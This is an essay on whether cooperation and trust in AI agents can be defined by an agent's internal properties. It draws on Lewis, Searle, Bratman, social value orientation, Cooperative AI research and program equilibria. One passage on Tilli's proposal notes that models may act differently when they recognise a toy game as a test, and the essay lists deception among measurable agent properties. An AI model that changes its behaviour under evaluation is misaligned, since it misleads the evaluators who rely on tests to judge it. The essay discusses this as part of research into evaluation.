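# Can cooperation and trust in AI agents be defined by internal properties alone?

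## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a software system, built around a trained model, that acts towards goals on somebody's behalf. It may order parts, book freight or negotiate with another firm's agent. People call such agents cooperative, or ask whether they are trustworthy, using words they first applied to each other. It is not obvious whether these words refer to an agent's internal states and tendencies, its relation to its partners, or its relation to the norms of the setting where it works.

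If cooperation depends only on an agent's internal properties, a laboratory can in principle establish once, before release, whether the agent is cooperative. If it also depends on the agent's setting, moving the agent to a new one can change whether it is cooperative, even if its code stays the same.

### Four words that people run together

Cooperating is an act that an agent performs with someone on a particular occasion. Being cooperative is a trait, which an agent can have even when it isn't dealing with anyone. Trusting is an attitude that one party, the trustor, takes towards another, the trustee. Being trustworthy is a trait of the trustee.

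Cooperation, cooperativeness, trust and trustworthiness often occur separately. A supplier who delivers only because he fears the penalty clause cooperates without being cooperative, and his customer may not trust him at all. *Trust and Cooperation*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Kuipers, discusses this kind of coerced cooperation, in which a credible threat of punishment removes the risk of exploitation that trust would otherwise have to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that someone can have good evidence for trusting a person who is in fact untrustworthy. An honest stranger may also be trusted by no one.

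Trust is also narrower than reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, but a clock that fails only disappoints its owner, while a friend who breaks a promise betrays him. Most philosophers therefore take trust to be reliance plus some further factor, though they disagree about what that factor is. Trust also usually has three terms: A trusts B to do X. A buyer may trust a supplier to ship on time but not to quote a fair price.

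An answer for one of the four words need not hold for the others, as Kuipers's definitions show. He defines cooperation as a relationship among agents, a process in which two or more of them act together for a common purpose or benefit. He defines trust as a psychological state, an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other party. On these definitions, trust might be definable by internal properties, but cooperation seems unlikely to be. Yet Kuipers also requires cooperating parties to have certain internal properties. He says the nodes of the internet do not cooperate when they pass data along by a shared protocol, because they have too little state and too little freedom of decision to count as agents. Internal properties could therefore be necessary for cooperation without being sufficient to define it, so the main difficulty is whether they are enough alone.

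### Internal and extrinsic properties

Philosophers call a property intrinsic, or internal, if a thing has it only because of how that thing is, and extrinsic if it also depends on something else. A brick's mass is intrinsic, but its weight is extrinsic because it also depends on the planet the brick is on. Being an uncle is extrinsic too, since a man becomes one when his sister has a child, even if nothing else about him changes.

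*Extrinsic properties* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1983) gives a now-standard way to distinguish internal from extrinsic properties. If something has an internal property, every perfect duplicate of it has that property too, whereas duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. The duplicate test applies this distinction by placing two identical agents in different settings and asking whether a word such as "cooperative" still applies to both. If it applies to only one, the word names something extrinsic.

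Lewis's examples of extrinsic properties include being in debt and thinking of Vienna. Thinking of Vienna is extrinsic, although it happens in the head, because it depends partly on the thinker's relation to the city. Trust in a particular supplier might likewise depend partly on a relation to that supplier, so calling trust an attitude does not establish that it is internal. Lewis also allowed that extrinsic properties can differ in how much internal content they have. Being a brother, for example, has more than being a sibling.

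A thing can gain or lose an extrinsic property without changing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died. His death was a real change in him, but in her it was what the philosopher Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge" change, a change only in which descriptions are true of her. If cooperating is extrinsic, an agent could likewise stop cooperating because something happened at the other firm, without any change in the agent.

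"Relational" and "extrinsic" differ in meaning, because some relations hold within a single thing. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a relation between parts of one body, so a duplicate of that body would share it. A relation between an agent's memory and its plan is likewise internal to the agent. Only relations to things outside the agent raise the question about cooperation.

Lewis knew that his account was circular, since it defines internal properties as those that duplicates share, and duplicates as things that share their internal properties. Jaegwon Kim had proposed a definition that avoids this circle, on which a property is internal if something could have it while being the only thing that exists (numbers and other necessary beings aside). Lewis replied that being alone passes this test but is plainly not internal. *Defining 'intrinsic'* (Lewis and Langton 1999) repairs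 Kim's proposal. Its basic requirement is independence from company: a thing can have the property alone or accompanied, and can lack it alone or accompanied. Some gerrymandered properties still meet this requirement, such as being either cubical and alone or else non-cubical and accompanied. So, as Langton and Lewis explained in answer to critics, the definition has two stages. It first sets aside such "either-or" properties and their negations to get the basic internal properties, and then counts as internal whatever one can build from the basic ones by logical combination.

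Kim's idea, though flawed, implies that the act of cooperating, taken at face value, is extrinsic, because an agent can't cooperate with a supplier's agent unless that other agent exists. The trait of being cooperative is different, since an agent with no partner in the world might still have it. A defender of an internal definition can reply that the partner's existence is a formality, and that what matters in the act is the agent's own contribution, meaning what it intends and what it is ready to do. The defender then has to explain what it is for an agent to be ready to do something.

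### Dispositions, functional roles and realization

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and being cooperative seems to be another. People who evaluate AI systems use "propensity" for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

The obvious analysis is that a thing has the disposition if it would show the behaviour if the conditions arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes problems with this analysis. A glass wrapped in packing material would no longer break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile, because the packing only masks the disposition. A filter that blocks an agent's messages to outsiders could mask a disposition to share information in the same way. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that the wrapped glass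 is disposed to break when struck without its packing but is not, as it stands, disposed to break when struck.

Many philosophers have thought that dispositions are internal, in the sense that duplicates under the same laws of nature would share them. The standard difficulty is Sydney Shoemaker's door key, which has the disposition to open his front door and loses it when he changes the lock, though the key itself stays the same. One answer is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick finds this answer inadequate and adds further cases, including vulnerability and visibility. Similarly, an AI agent could lose its tendency to reach agreement with a supplier's agent because the supplier replaced that agent, even if nothing inside the first agent changed. An internal definition of cooperation based on dispositions therefore has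 to use dispositions that duplicates would share.

A functional role is what a state does within a larger system. Functionalism, a doctrine about the mind, holds that a state is a pain or a desire because of its role in the cognitive system it belongs to, not because of what it is made of. On this view, silicon and nerve tissue could have the same kinds of state. This kind of role is inside the agent, unlike a role in a firm or a market, such as buyer or auctioneer, which depends on other parties.

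Lower-level facts realize a higher-level property when something has that property in virtue of them. One object may be fragile because its atomic structure is irregular, and another because the bonds between its molecules are weak. Different facts realize the same property in the two objects, which makes fragility a simple example of multiple realization. It is harder to say whether a social relation such as cooperation also has multiple realizations, and what would follow if it did.

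One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical detail. But it is still a forgery and would fetch much less at auction, so being a forgery and auction value do not supervene on that detail. If cooperating supervened on an agent's internal properties, internally identical agents could never differ in whether they cooperate. If it does not, it may still supervene on the agent together with its surroundings, so a definition that refers to those surroundings need not be vague or mysterious.

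### Definition, cause and evidence

An agent's internal properties might define cooperation, cause it, or be evidence of it, and these three claims sound similar. If the properties define cooperation, then cooperating is nothing more than having them.

Debt, from Lewis's list, shows the difference between what causes a condition, what is evidence of it, and what it consists in. A man's spending habits may cause his debts, and a bank that knows those habits can make a fair guess at what he owes. But being in debt consists in owing something to a creditor, and a duplicate of the man with the same habits may owe nothing because a relative pays his bills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives another example: a mark that a surgeon makes on the skin is not a mosquito bite, even if its internal features are identical to those of a real one. Those features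 are still good evidence of a bite, so a doctor who sees such a mark in August will diagnose one and will nearly always be right.

A person can consistently believe that training an AI agent to be candid and keep its commitments makes it more likely to cooperate once a firm deploys it, and that tests revealing those dispositions are good evidence that it will. The same person can hold that cooperating means standing in some relation to a partner or a norm, and that an exact duplicate of the agent might not stand in that relation. These views are compatible because the causal and evidential claims only need to hold in usual circumstances, whereas a definition has to fit every possible case. A single pair of duplicates, one cooperating and the other not, would refute the internal definition and leave the other two claims almost unaffected.

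The opposite mistake is to infer a definition from a reliable correlation. By a law of physics, metals that differ in electrical conductivity also differ in thermal conductivity, but neither property defines the other. Even necessary covariation is not enough. A perfect sphere's surface area and volume cannot vary independently, yet neither defines the other. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an old worry that supervenience in general might only indicate a relation of dependence without being one. So the duplicate test can refute an internal definition, but it would not prove one even if an agent passed it in every setting.

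### Two copies of one purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer runs two copies of an AI agent that buys components. Each copy tells another firm's agent how many components the manufacturer expects to need next quarter, and receives that firm's forecast in return. The first copy does this under a joint supply contract between the two firms, while the second does it with a rival bidder in an auction. Are both copies cooperating?

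The duplicate test is only a thought experiment for people, but it is close to ordinary practice for software, since a firm can load the same files on two machines. The machines will not match molecule for molecule, but their states can match in functional role, which is the similarity that matters here. If the system picks its words partly at random, the copies may produce different outputs even though they share a disposition, but in the example their messages are identical.

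Whether the two copies are duplicates depends on what counts as part of the agent. A narrow boundary includes only the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A wider one also includes its prompt (the instructions it works under), its memory and its tools. Suppose an engineer pastes the contract into the first copy's prompt and the auction rules into the second's. The copies are still duplicates in different settings if the agent is only the weights. But if the prompt is part of the agent, they differ internally, and different verdicts on them would not count against an internal definition.

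On a similar problem in the philosophy of mind, *What Is Externalism?* argues that the boundary of the "internal" should not be drawn at the skin. For AI agents, the wider boundary, which includes the prompt, memory and tools as well as the weights, seems better because firms deploy the whole assembly and the weights alone can't buy anything. The weights can then simply be called "the model". The agent's means of calling a supplier's database can count as part of the agent, but the records in that database belong to its surroundings. A fair test using this boundary must give both copies the same prompt and memory, including, say, an instruction to exchange forecasts with the counterpart that the firm has designated. The contract and the auction rules stay in the firms' files, and neither copy has read them.

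There are three competing views of the case. The internal view is that an agent's states and dispositions alone define cooperation and trust, which implies the same verdict on both copies. The relational view is that the definition must mention partners and outcomes, but not norms. The norm-based view is that the definition must mention deployment norms, which are the rules, roles, mandates or shared expectations that determine what an agent ought to do where it is deployed.

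There is a similar dispute in social ontology, the study of what social things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) traces to John Stuart Mill a family of theories on which the psychological states of individual people determine all social facts. Margaret Gilbert holds instead that sociality arises from norms and commitments, so she hesitates to call a mere crowd social. But someone can accept a theory of Mill's kind without accepting the internal view of a single agent, because two people's states together might settle that they are cooperating when neither person's states would alone.

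Norms may also be relevant to cooperation in two ways. They may help explain how people came to have the category of cooperation, as customs explain how a society came to distinguish animal sacrifice from other ritual slaughter. Or they may be among the conditions that a particular act must meet to count as cooperation. Defenders of the internal view can accept the historical claim without giving up their view. Defenders of the norm-based view make the claim about conditions, so they have to show that the contract or the auction rules affect whether this exchange of forecasts between these two agents is cooperation.

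## The view that cooperating is a matter of intentions and dispositions

The best support for the internal view comes from cases in which two groups of people make the same movements but only one group is cooperating. If an onlooker couldn't tell the groups apart, the difference seems to lie in what the people intend. John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) centers on such a case, and philosophers still argue about joint action largely in his terms.

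### Searle's we-intentions

Searle imagines people scattered around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Each would have run there whatever the others did. He then imagines a ballet performed in the park, in which the choreography has the dancers converge on the same shelter. The two groups' movements may be indistinguishable, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle concludes that the difference is mental. Each dancer has a we-intention, which she would express by saying "we are running to the shelter", and her intention to run there herself derives from it. The people escaping the rain have only I-intentions.

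In 1988, Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed something close to a reduction of we-intentions to I-intentions and beliefs. On their account, a member of a group intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts Searle's counterexample, in which the graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory that an invisible hand turns selfishness to the general good. Each sets out to pursue his own interests, and intends by doing so to play his part in helping humanity. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but it is implausible that they act together. Adding "in cooperation with the others" to each graduate's intention would exclude the case, but only by using the idea that Tuomela and Miller set out to explain. Searle therefore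 treats the we-intention as primitive, meaning that it cannot be broken down into I-intentions and beliefs.

Searle holds that a primitive "we" doesn't require a group mind. He sets two conditions on any account of we-intentions, both of which Ludwig (2007) accepts in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so all consciousness is in individual brains. The second is that the structure of a person's intentions can't depend on whether he is right about what is going on around him. For example, a man can intend to open a door that is only painted on a wall. Searle infers that even a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all false, could have any we-intention that a dancer has. Suppose a passer-by thinks you are pushing a stalled car and leans in to help. On Searle's view, he has the intention "we are pushing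 the car" even if you are only stretching your calves before a run, or if he is hallucinating and nobody is there.

Searle still has to explain how a we-intention in one person's head moves that person's body. He considers two cooks, Jones and Smith, who make a hollandaise sauce together, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. If Jones intends only to stir and Smith only to pour, Jones might merely have noticed Smith pouring and taken advantage of it. Even if each also intends the sauce to get mixed as a result, each might be taking advantage of the other. But if Jones has only a general we-intention to mix the sauce, it doesn't specify what he himself is to do. Searle's solution is an intention with a part and a whole: Jones intends the collective act of mixing by means of his own act of stirring. Likewise, a football player intends to block an opponent as part of his team's executing a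 pass play, and this intention is entirely the player's own even though its content includes the team.

If functionalism is true, an AI agent could have an intention of this form too. Either both copies of the purchasing agent would then have it or neither would, whichever firm each was dealing with.

The park case supports the internal view less than it seems to. It compares people who make the same movements with different intentions, whereas the duplicate test places the same kind of agent in different surroundings. So the park case may show that people need the right intentions to cooperate, but it can't show that those intentions are enough. (The surroundings in the park also differ somewhat, since only the dancers have a choreographer.) Some philosophers doubt even the first point. Those who follow Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action, not as a separate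 state behind it, so they may not accept that a difference in intention is an internal difference. Others think that people can do things jointly without intending them, as when many polluters together ruin a lake, though it is debatable whether the polluters really act jointly.

Ludwig raises a different doubt, which is compatible with the internal view. If you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help, you now believe that he is pushing with you, and you intend to go on pushing with him. But it is hard to believe that your intention has become a different kind of mental state. Ludwig would rather say that its content has changed, so that you now intend that the two of you push the car. A defender of the internal view can accept this and give up Searle's primitive, because the content of your intention is also in your head.

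### What Bratman asks of each partner

Michael Bratman also works with ordinary intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to demystify shared intention by analysing it into mental states of individuals that are not themselves social. His *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) names three features of such activity. Mutual responsiveness means that each participant tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions. Commitment to the joint activity means that each intends that they do it, though perhaps for different reasons. Commitment to mutual support means that each is ready to help the other play his part.

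Bratman argues that if you and I are to paint a house together in a way that has these features, each of us must intend that we paint it. But if I plan to paint it all green and you plan to paint it all purple, we don't yet share an intention. So each of us must also intend that our subplans (our detailed plans for painting the house) mesh, meaning that we can carry out both. It isn't enough for them to mesh by luck, because partners who wouldn't try to make their subplans mesh again if they stopped doing so would lack a cooperative attitude.

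Bratman adds that the description of the activity must be neutral about whether it is cooperative. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, finds this requirement somewhat superfluous. But Bratman needs it, because his account would be circular in the way Searle complained of if each painter had to intend that they paint *cooperatively*.

Intending that "we" do something is problematic, since what you do is up to you. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work on we-intentions came before Searle's, saw that "I intend that we do it" might only mean that I will do whatever it takes to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) quotes his remark that influence over people would then matter to planning just as influence over "sticks or stones" does. In Bratman's example, I intend that we go to New York together, and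 I plan to achieve this by throwing you into the boot of my car. To exclude such cases, he requires each participant to intend that the activity come about partly through the other's intention. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out his later account, which keeps this requirement and adds conditions on how the participants' states are connected.

Another of Bratman's cases supports the internal view better than the park case does. Two singers perform a duet, each following the other closely and intending that they sing it, but neither would help if the other lost her place. Bratman counts the duet as joint and intentional but not as shared cooperative activity, because the singers lack the commitment to mutual support. Neither loses her place, so the duet might have sounded exactly the same if they'd had that commitment. They fail to cooperate because they lack a disposition that they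 would not have needed that evening.

It is possible, then, to sort the parts of Bratman's account by whether an agent could have them on its own.

| Part of the account | What it requires | Could one agent have it with no partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention in favour of the joint activity | The agent intends that "we" do it, through the partner's own intention and with subplans that mesh | Yes, if someone who wrongly believes he has a partner can still intend this |
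| Commitment to mutual support | Each would help the other play his part | One side's readiness, yes; the other side's readiness belongs to the partner |
| Interdependence | Each one's intention persists partly because the other's does | No |
| Common knowledge | Both know that the conditions hold, and know that both know it | No; a lone agent can only believe it |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each adjusts plans and actions to the other's, towards the common end | No; a lone agent can only be ready to adjust |

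Suppose the supplier's agent has been adjusting its delivery plans to each forecast from the purchasing agent. The supplier then installs an update that makes its agent ignore the forecasts and send back a standard figure. This ends the mutual responsiveness, and with it the shared cooperative activity, although the purchasing agent has not changed and may not notice for weeks. Bratman builds cooperation entirely out of individual minds and their interactions, but he treats a shared intention as a structure of intentions that several people have between them. He therefore doesn't hold the internal view as applied to a single agent.

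After the update, the purchasing agent is still ready to adjust and to help. The internal view should be most plausible for this kind of readiness, and psychologists have tried to measure something closely related in people.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's gains relative to their own. Psychologists treat it as a fairly stable trait that differs between individuals. Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf introduced a widely used test of it, the slider measure, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). In each of the test's six items, participants choose one of nine ways to divide points, which are worth money, between themselves and an anonymous stranger.

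The items come from four fixed divisions, each of which suits one type of person. An altruist would choose 50 points for herself and 100 for the stranger, a prosocial person 85 for each, and an individualist 100 for herself and 50 for the stranger. A competitive person would choose 85 for herself and 15 for the stranger, because this puts her furthest ahead. Each item runs from one of these divisions to another, and six items cover all the pairs. The experimenter averages what the participant gave to herself and to the stranger over the six items, and calculates an angle:

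angle = arctan [(average to the other − 50) ÷ (average to self − 50)]

The formula subtracts 50 because the four divisions lie, up to rounding, on a circle centred at 50 points for each person. Suppose a participant gives herself 85 points on average and the stranger 70. Her angle is arctan (20 ÷ 35), or about 29.7 degrees. Murphy and his colleagues class anyone between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as prosocial, so she falls near the lower end of that group. Altruists score above that range, individualists between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees, and competitive people below −12.04. A person who always takes the most she can, and is generous only in the one item where generosity doesn't reduce her own points, scores about 7.8 degrees.

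The stranger in this test can't reciprocate, refuse or cheat, because he never makes a move. The participant would choose the same way if the experimenter had invented him. The angle is therefore about as close as we can get to measuring a cooperative trait that a person has without a partner. It also gives the internal view a quantity that can vary by degrees, which Searle's we-intentions don't provide.

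But the angle measures a motive, and people can cooperate without that motive or have it and still not cooperate. A prosocial person may refuse to cooperate if she expects her partner to cheat. Representatives of rival parties may work together to pass a law although each finds the other's reasons for it unacceptable. An AI agent may also place no value on points, in which case its choices might show only how it answers questions of this type. Social value orientation is at best one part of being cooperative, and an internal account will need others.

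### Agent properties in place of game outcomes

Cecilia Tilli offers a longer list of ingredients in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Researchers have often studied this by having language models play classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tilli gives several reasons why more of these games are unlikely to help.

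Simple games don't resemble the settings where firms will use agents, and in complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just reasons well. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models' choices depended heavily on how the experimenter framed the game, even when the payoffs stayed the same. The classic games are also likely to be in the models' training data. Toy games are easy to recognise as tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise one. She also judged that the agents of the time were not very strategic, so a model might "cooperate" because it had failed to see how to exploit the other player. An evaluator who mistook this for goodwill would be falsely reassured about more capable successors.

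That last argument has the same form as Searle's about the park. Tilli wants to distinguish between two agents that make the same move, one because it values the joint outcome and the other because it hasn't understood the game. She proposes to break cooperative behaviour down into the capabilities and propensities that produce it. Some researchers would establish how a property affects outcomes when agents interact. One such study found that prompting agents to ask "what if everybody does that?" led them to use a common resource more sustainably. Other researchers would measure how far a particular agent has the property, using many tasks so that the result doesn't depend on a single framing.

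The list, which grew out of a workshop at the 2025 Cooperative AI Summer Retreat, has five clusters:

- *Fundamental motivational drivers* include altruism, impartiality, how heavily the agent discounts the future, and "positional preferences" such as spite or a wish to end up ahead of others.
- *Modelling itself and others* covers the ability to predict what other agents want and will do, to judge whether they are trustworthy, and to assess one's own abilities.
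- *Communication and commitments* includes keeping commitments at a cost, communicating credibly, and also persuasion, coercion and deception.
- *Normative intelligence and behaviour* covers recognising social norms, following them, sanctioning those who break them and proposing new institutions.
- *Strategic intelligence and behaviour* includes goal-directedness, consistency, finding improvements that leave nobody worse off, and resistance to exploitation.

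Altruism and positional preferences cover roughly what the slider measures, with spite at the negative end. Many of the other properties have nothing to do with goodwill. Deception is on Tilli's list because an agent's ability to deceive and its tendency to do so each help predict what happens when it meets other agents. Tilli says that whether a property on her list is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and the context in which it is deployed.

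This caveat is compatible with the internal view, because an agent can have a property whether or not that property is welcome in a given setting. The same talent for keeping information private may help a negotiator and hinder a member of a research team. The caveat is a problem for the internal view only if calling an agent "cooperative" is partly praise. Whether the word applies would then depend partly on the setting, even after an evaluator had measured every property on the list.

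Some of the listed properties also aren't internal. Exploitability, which Tilli describes as how easily other agents can exploit this one, depends on how clever those agents are, so a duplicate of the agent would be less exploitable among less clever agents. Exploitability resembles vulnerability, which McKitrick gives as an example of a disposition that isn't internal. By contrast, two duplicates could share a tendency to follow whatever norms they identify, even if they live under different norms and so behave differently.

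The proposal also doesn't depend on defining cooperation by internal properties. Tilli wants to know which properties cause good outcomes and how to detect them, and she would still use simulated scenarios to check whether agents with given properties interact as predicted.

### The agent with no partner

The passer-by who leans on the stalled car while you stretch your calves is trying to push it with you, but he isn't doing so. Searle can agree, since on his view the passer-by has the we-intention but is mistaken about you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between having a we-intention, which may be independent of other people, and acting with others, which depends on there being others to whom one is suitably related. An agent's internal states therefore don't define the *act* of cooperating, because two duplicates can lean on two cars with the same intention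 when only one of them has a partner who is pushing too.

The philosopher Anthonie Meijers rejects even the claim that a lone agent can have the intention "we intend to do it". In *Social Reality, Relations and Searle's Ontological Individualism*, he distinguishes this intention from "I intend to do it" and "I intend that we do it", both of which a single person can have. "We intend to do it" has a plural subject, and Meijers finds it unintelligible that one individual could supply it. Searle's position implies that a solitary brain could have the intention "we intend to perform an opera", which Meijers regards as reducing the position to absurdity.

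Ludwig's reading of Searle somewhat weakens this argument. Ludwig, too, finds it unclear how "we intend" could describe a state of one person, and suggests understanding it as "I intend that we". Meijers accepts that an individual can have that intention, so the dispute about the lone brain is partly about which intention to call "collective".

Meijers has another argument that this rewording doesn't answer. When two people agree to go out for dinner, or a committee jointly accepts a view, each person acquires some claim on the others. Committee members may correct a colleague who contradicts the view they accepted. If the "collective" belief were only a state of one member, it could never give that member a claim on anybody else's beliefs. A brain in a vat may be convinced that others owe it something when nobody does. *Can collective intentionality be individualized?* (2003) likewise concludes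 that the internalist account cannot capture the normative side of social life and that a relational one must replace it. Margaret Gilbert makes people's claims on each other central to her theory of joint commitment. Not everyone accepts that cooperation always creates such claims, so this argument is only as strong as the examples of agreement it rests on.

Schmid (2009), in *Overcoming the "cartesian brainwash"*, argues that so many philosophers started from the individual mind because they feared the group mind. Meijers thinks that this fear rests on a false choice, because individuals can stand in relations to one another without any further mind above them. But on his alternative, two people can hold one intention between them, and it is hard to say where that intention is. Johansson, another critic of Searle, also believes in such jointly held intentions but thinks that only a direct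 realist can defend them. Direct realists hold that minds are in direct contact with the world, not with inner images of it.

Meijers also appeals to Bertrand Russell's argument that relations do not reduce to properties of single things. If line L is longer than line M, "longer than M" is not an internal property of L, because it involves M. This is correct, but the lengths of L and M together are enough to determine that L is longer. Likewise, the states of both agents together might determine whether they cooperate.

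A case from Ludwig casts doubt on this compromise. Jules, Jim and Jill are inmates of three institutions for the criminally insane, far apart. Each dreams that an angel orders them to join unnamed others in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and each dream assigns a different part of the bridge. All three escape, plant their explosives on the same day without meeting, and set them off at about the same time. Their intentions fit together, each correctly believes that there are partners, and the bridge falls. Ludwig concludes that they didn't destroy it together intentionally, because their intentions matched by accident. He presents the case as a difficulty for Searle's account but doesn't regard it as decisive. If he is right about the case, matching mental states are not enough for acting together, and the agents also need some connection, such as knowledge of one another or an agreement.

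A defender of the internal view can concede that the act of cooperating depends on more than an agent's internal properties, but hold that the trait of being cooperative does not. An agent's cooperativeness then depends on how it would treat a partner if it had one, and its duplicates would be disposed to act the same way. This is a good reply, and it fits both the unhelpful singers and the slider measure.

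The reply makes the definition of the trait depend on the definition of the act. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble, but explaining solubility still requires mentioning dissolving and a liquid. Similarly, being cooperative is a readiness to cooperate, and defining that readiness requires saying what cooperating is. If cooperating requires a responsive partner, then the definition of the trait must mention partners, though only as partners the agent might have.

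The choice of possible partners also matters. The Cooperative AI Foundation proposal warns that an agent may show a property in one group of agents and not in another. For example, a purchasing agent might exchange honest forecasts with agents built on its own model and bluff all others. This is a single complex disposition that every duplicate shares, so the internal view can describe the agent completely. It is less clear whether the agent is cooperative. A manufacturer whose suppliers all use that model will call it cooperative, but one whose suppliers use other models will disagree. The defender could define the word relative to a standard range of partners, as chemists state solubility for a particular liquid and temperature, but nothing inside the agent determines what that range should be.

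## The view that cooperating depends on partners and payoffs

If nothing inside an agent determines which partners matter, the definition of cooperation can include the partners themselves and each party's payoff. The relational view defines cooperation this way. Much of the research on cooperation among AI systems assumes something like this view, though few researchers argue for it as a definition.

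### Joint welfare

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. They take each agent's basic preferences as given, so an agent's welfare is roughly how well those preferences are satisfied. On this usage, getting better at cooperation by definition benefits the agents who cooperate.

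Whether agents can cooperate depends on how their payoffs relate. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'. In games of pure conflict, whatever raises one agent's payoff lowers the others', so cooperation is impossible. Games between these extremes have mixed motives. Suppose a firm enters one copy of an agent in a chess final and sends another to haggle over a used lorry. The copies have the same dispositions, but only the haggling copy has an opportunity to cooperate.

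Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the players a reason to work together, if only against the third. A change in the rules can also create common interest between the same players, for example by giving one player the option of helping another at some loss to itself.

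In the board game Diplomacy, players who control rival powers negotiate alliances, but the game as a whole is zero-sum, so the players' total welfare can't measure how well they cooperate. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the rules so that the total can vary, and measures language models' cooperative capabilities by the social welfare they attain.

One reason to define cooperation by its outcomes is that the skills involved can also do harm. An agent that understands others well can find agreements they will accept, but it can also deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats. In a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin therefore argued for improving the skills that reliably raise social welfare, and presented early work on measuring them. The Foundation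 likewise describes cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments". *Cooperative AI*, a post by a member of its staff, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across a wide range of environments and other agents. The post adds that people in the field have not agreed on a definition, and the Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course for newcomers, calls a formal definition "tricky".

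Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They began with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and added a wide range of co-players. Each scenario combines an environment, such as haggling or collective action by workers, with a background strategy that some of the agents follow. In "resident" scenarios most of the population are copies of the agent under test, and in "visitor" scenarios most follow the background strategy. The score depends on the proportion of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies, so it depends on the scenario as well as the agent. In the 2024 contest some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade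 others or enforce norms.

Game theorists have included partners in the definition more formally. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) defines a socially intelligent class of agents by two conditions. Every member must be consistent, meaning that it rarely does much worse than if it had stuck to one good choice throughout, whoever its partner is. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning that together they come close to a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. This is roughly an outcome where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy, and where no other such outcome is better for both. Compatibility is a relation between two agents, so no agent has it by itself. A single agent counts as socially intelligent if a class containing only that agent meets both conditions, which in effect requires it to do well with a copy of itself.

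An agent can meet that standard and still fail to cooperate with nearly everyone else. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) shows how to build such an agent from any socially intelligent class. Members of the new class open with an arbitrary sequence of moves that serves as a secret code. If the other player doesn't give the expected moves in return, they immediately switch to some other consistent strategy. The new class is as socially intelligent as the original, but its members cooperate only with agents that know the code. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) sets the goal that an AI agent should cooperate with a partner drawn from a particular population nearly as well as members of that population cooperate with each other.

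### Programs that read each other's code

An older, simpler idea related to the secret code makes the dependence on partners easy to calculate. Suppose two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they choose separately and only once, they are likely to defect and get 1 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it moves. He called two programs a program equilibrium if either player would expect to lose by switching to a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as an ordinary equilibrium in the larger game of choosing which program to play.

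One program that achieves it compares its partner's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and credits versions of it to Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one can get at most 1. No one can exploit CliqueBot, but its cooperation is fragile. If a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the two copies will defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does.

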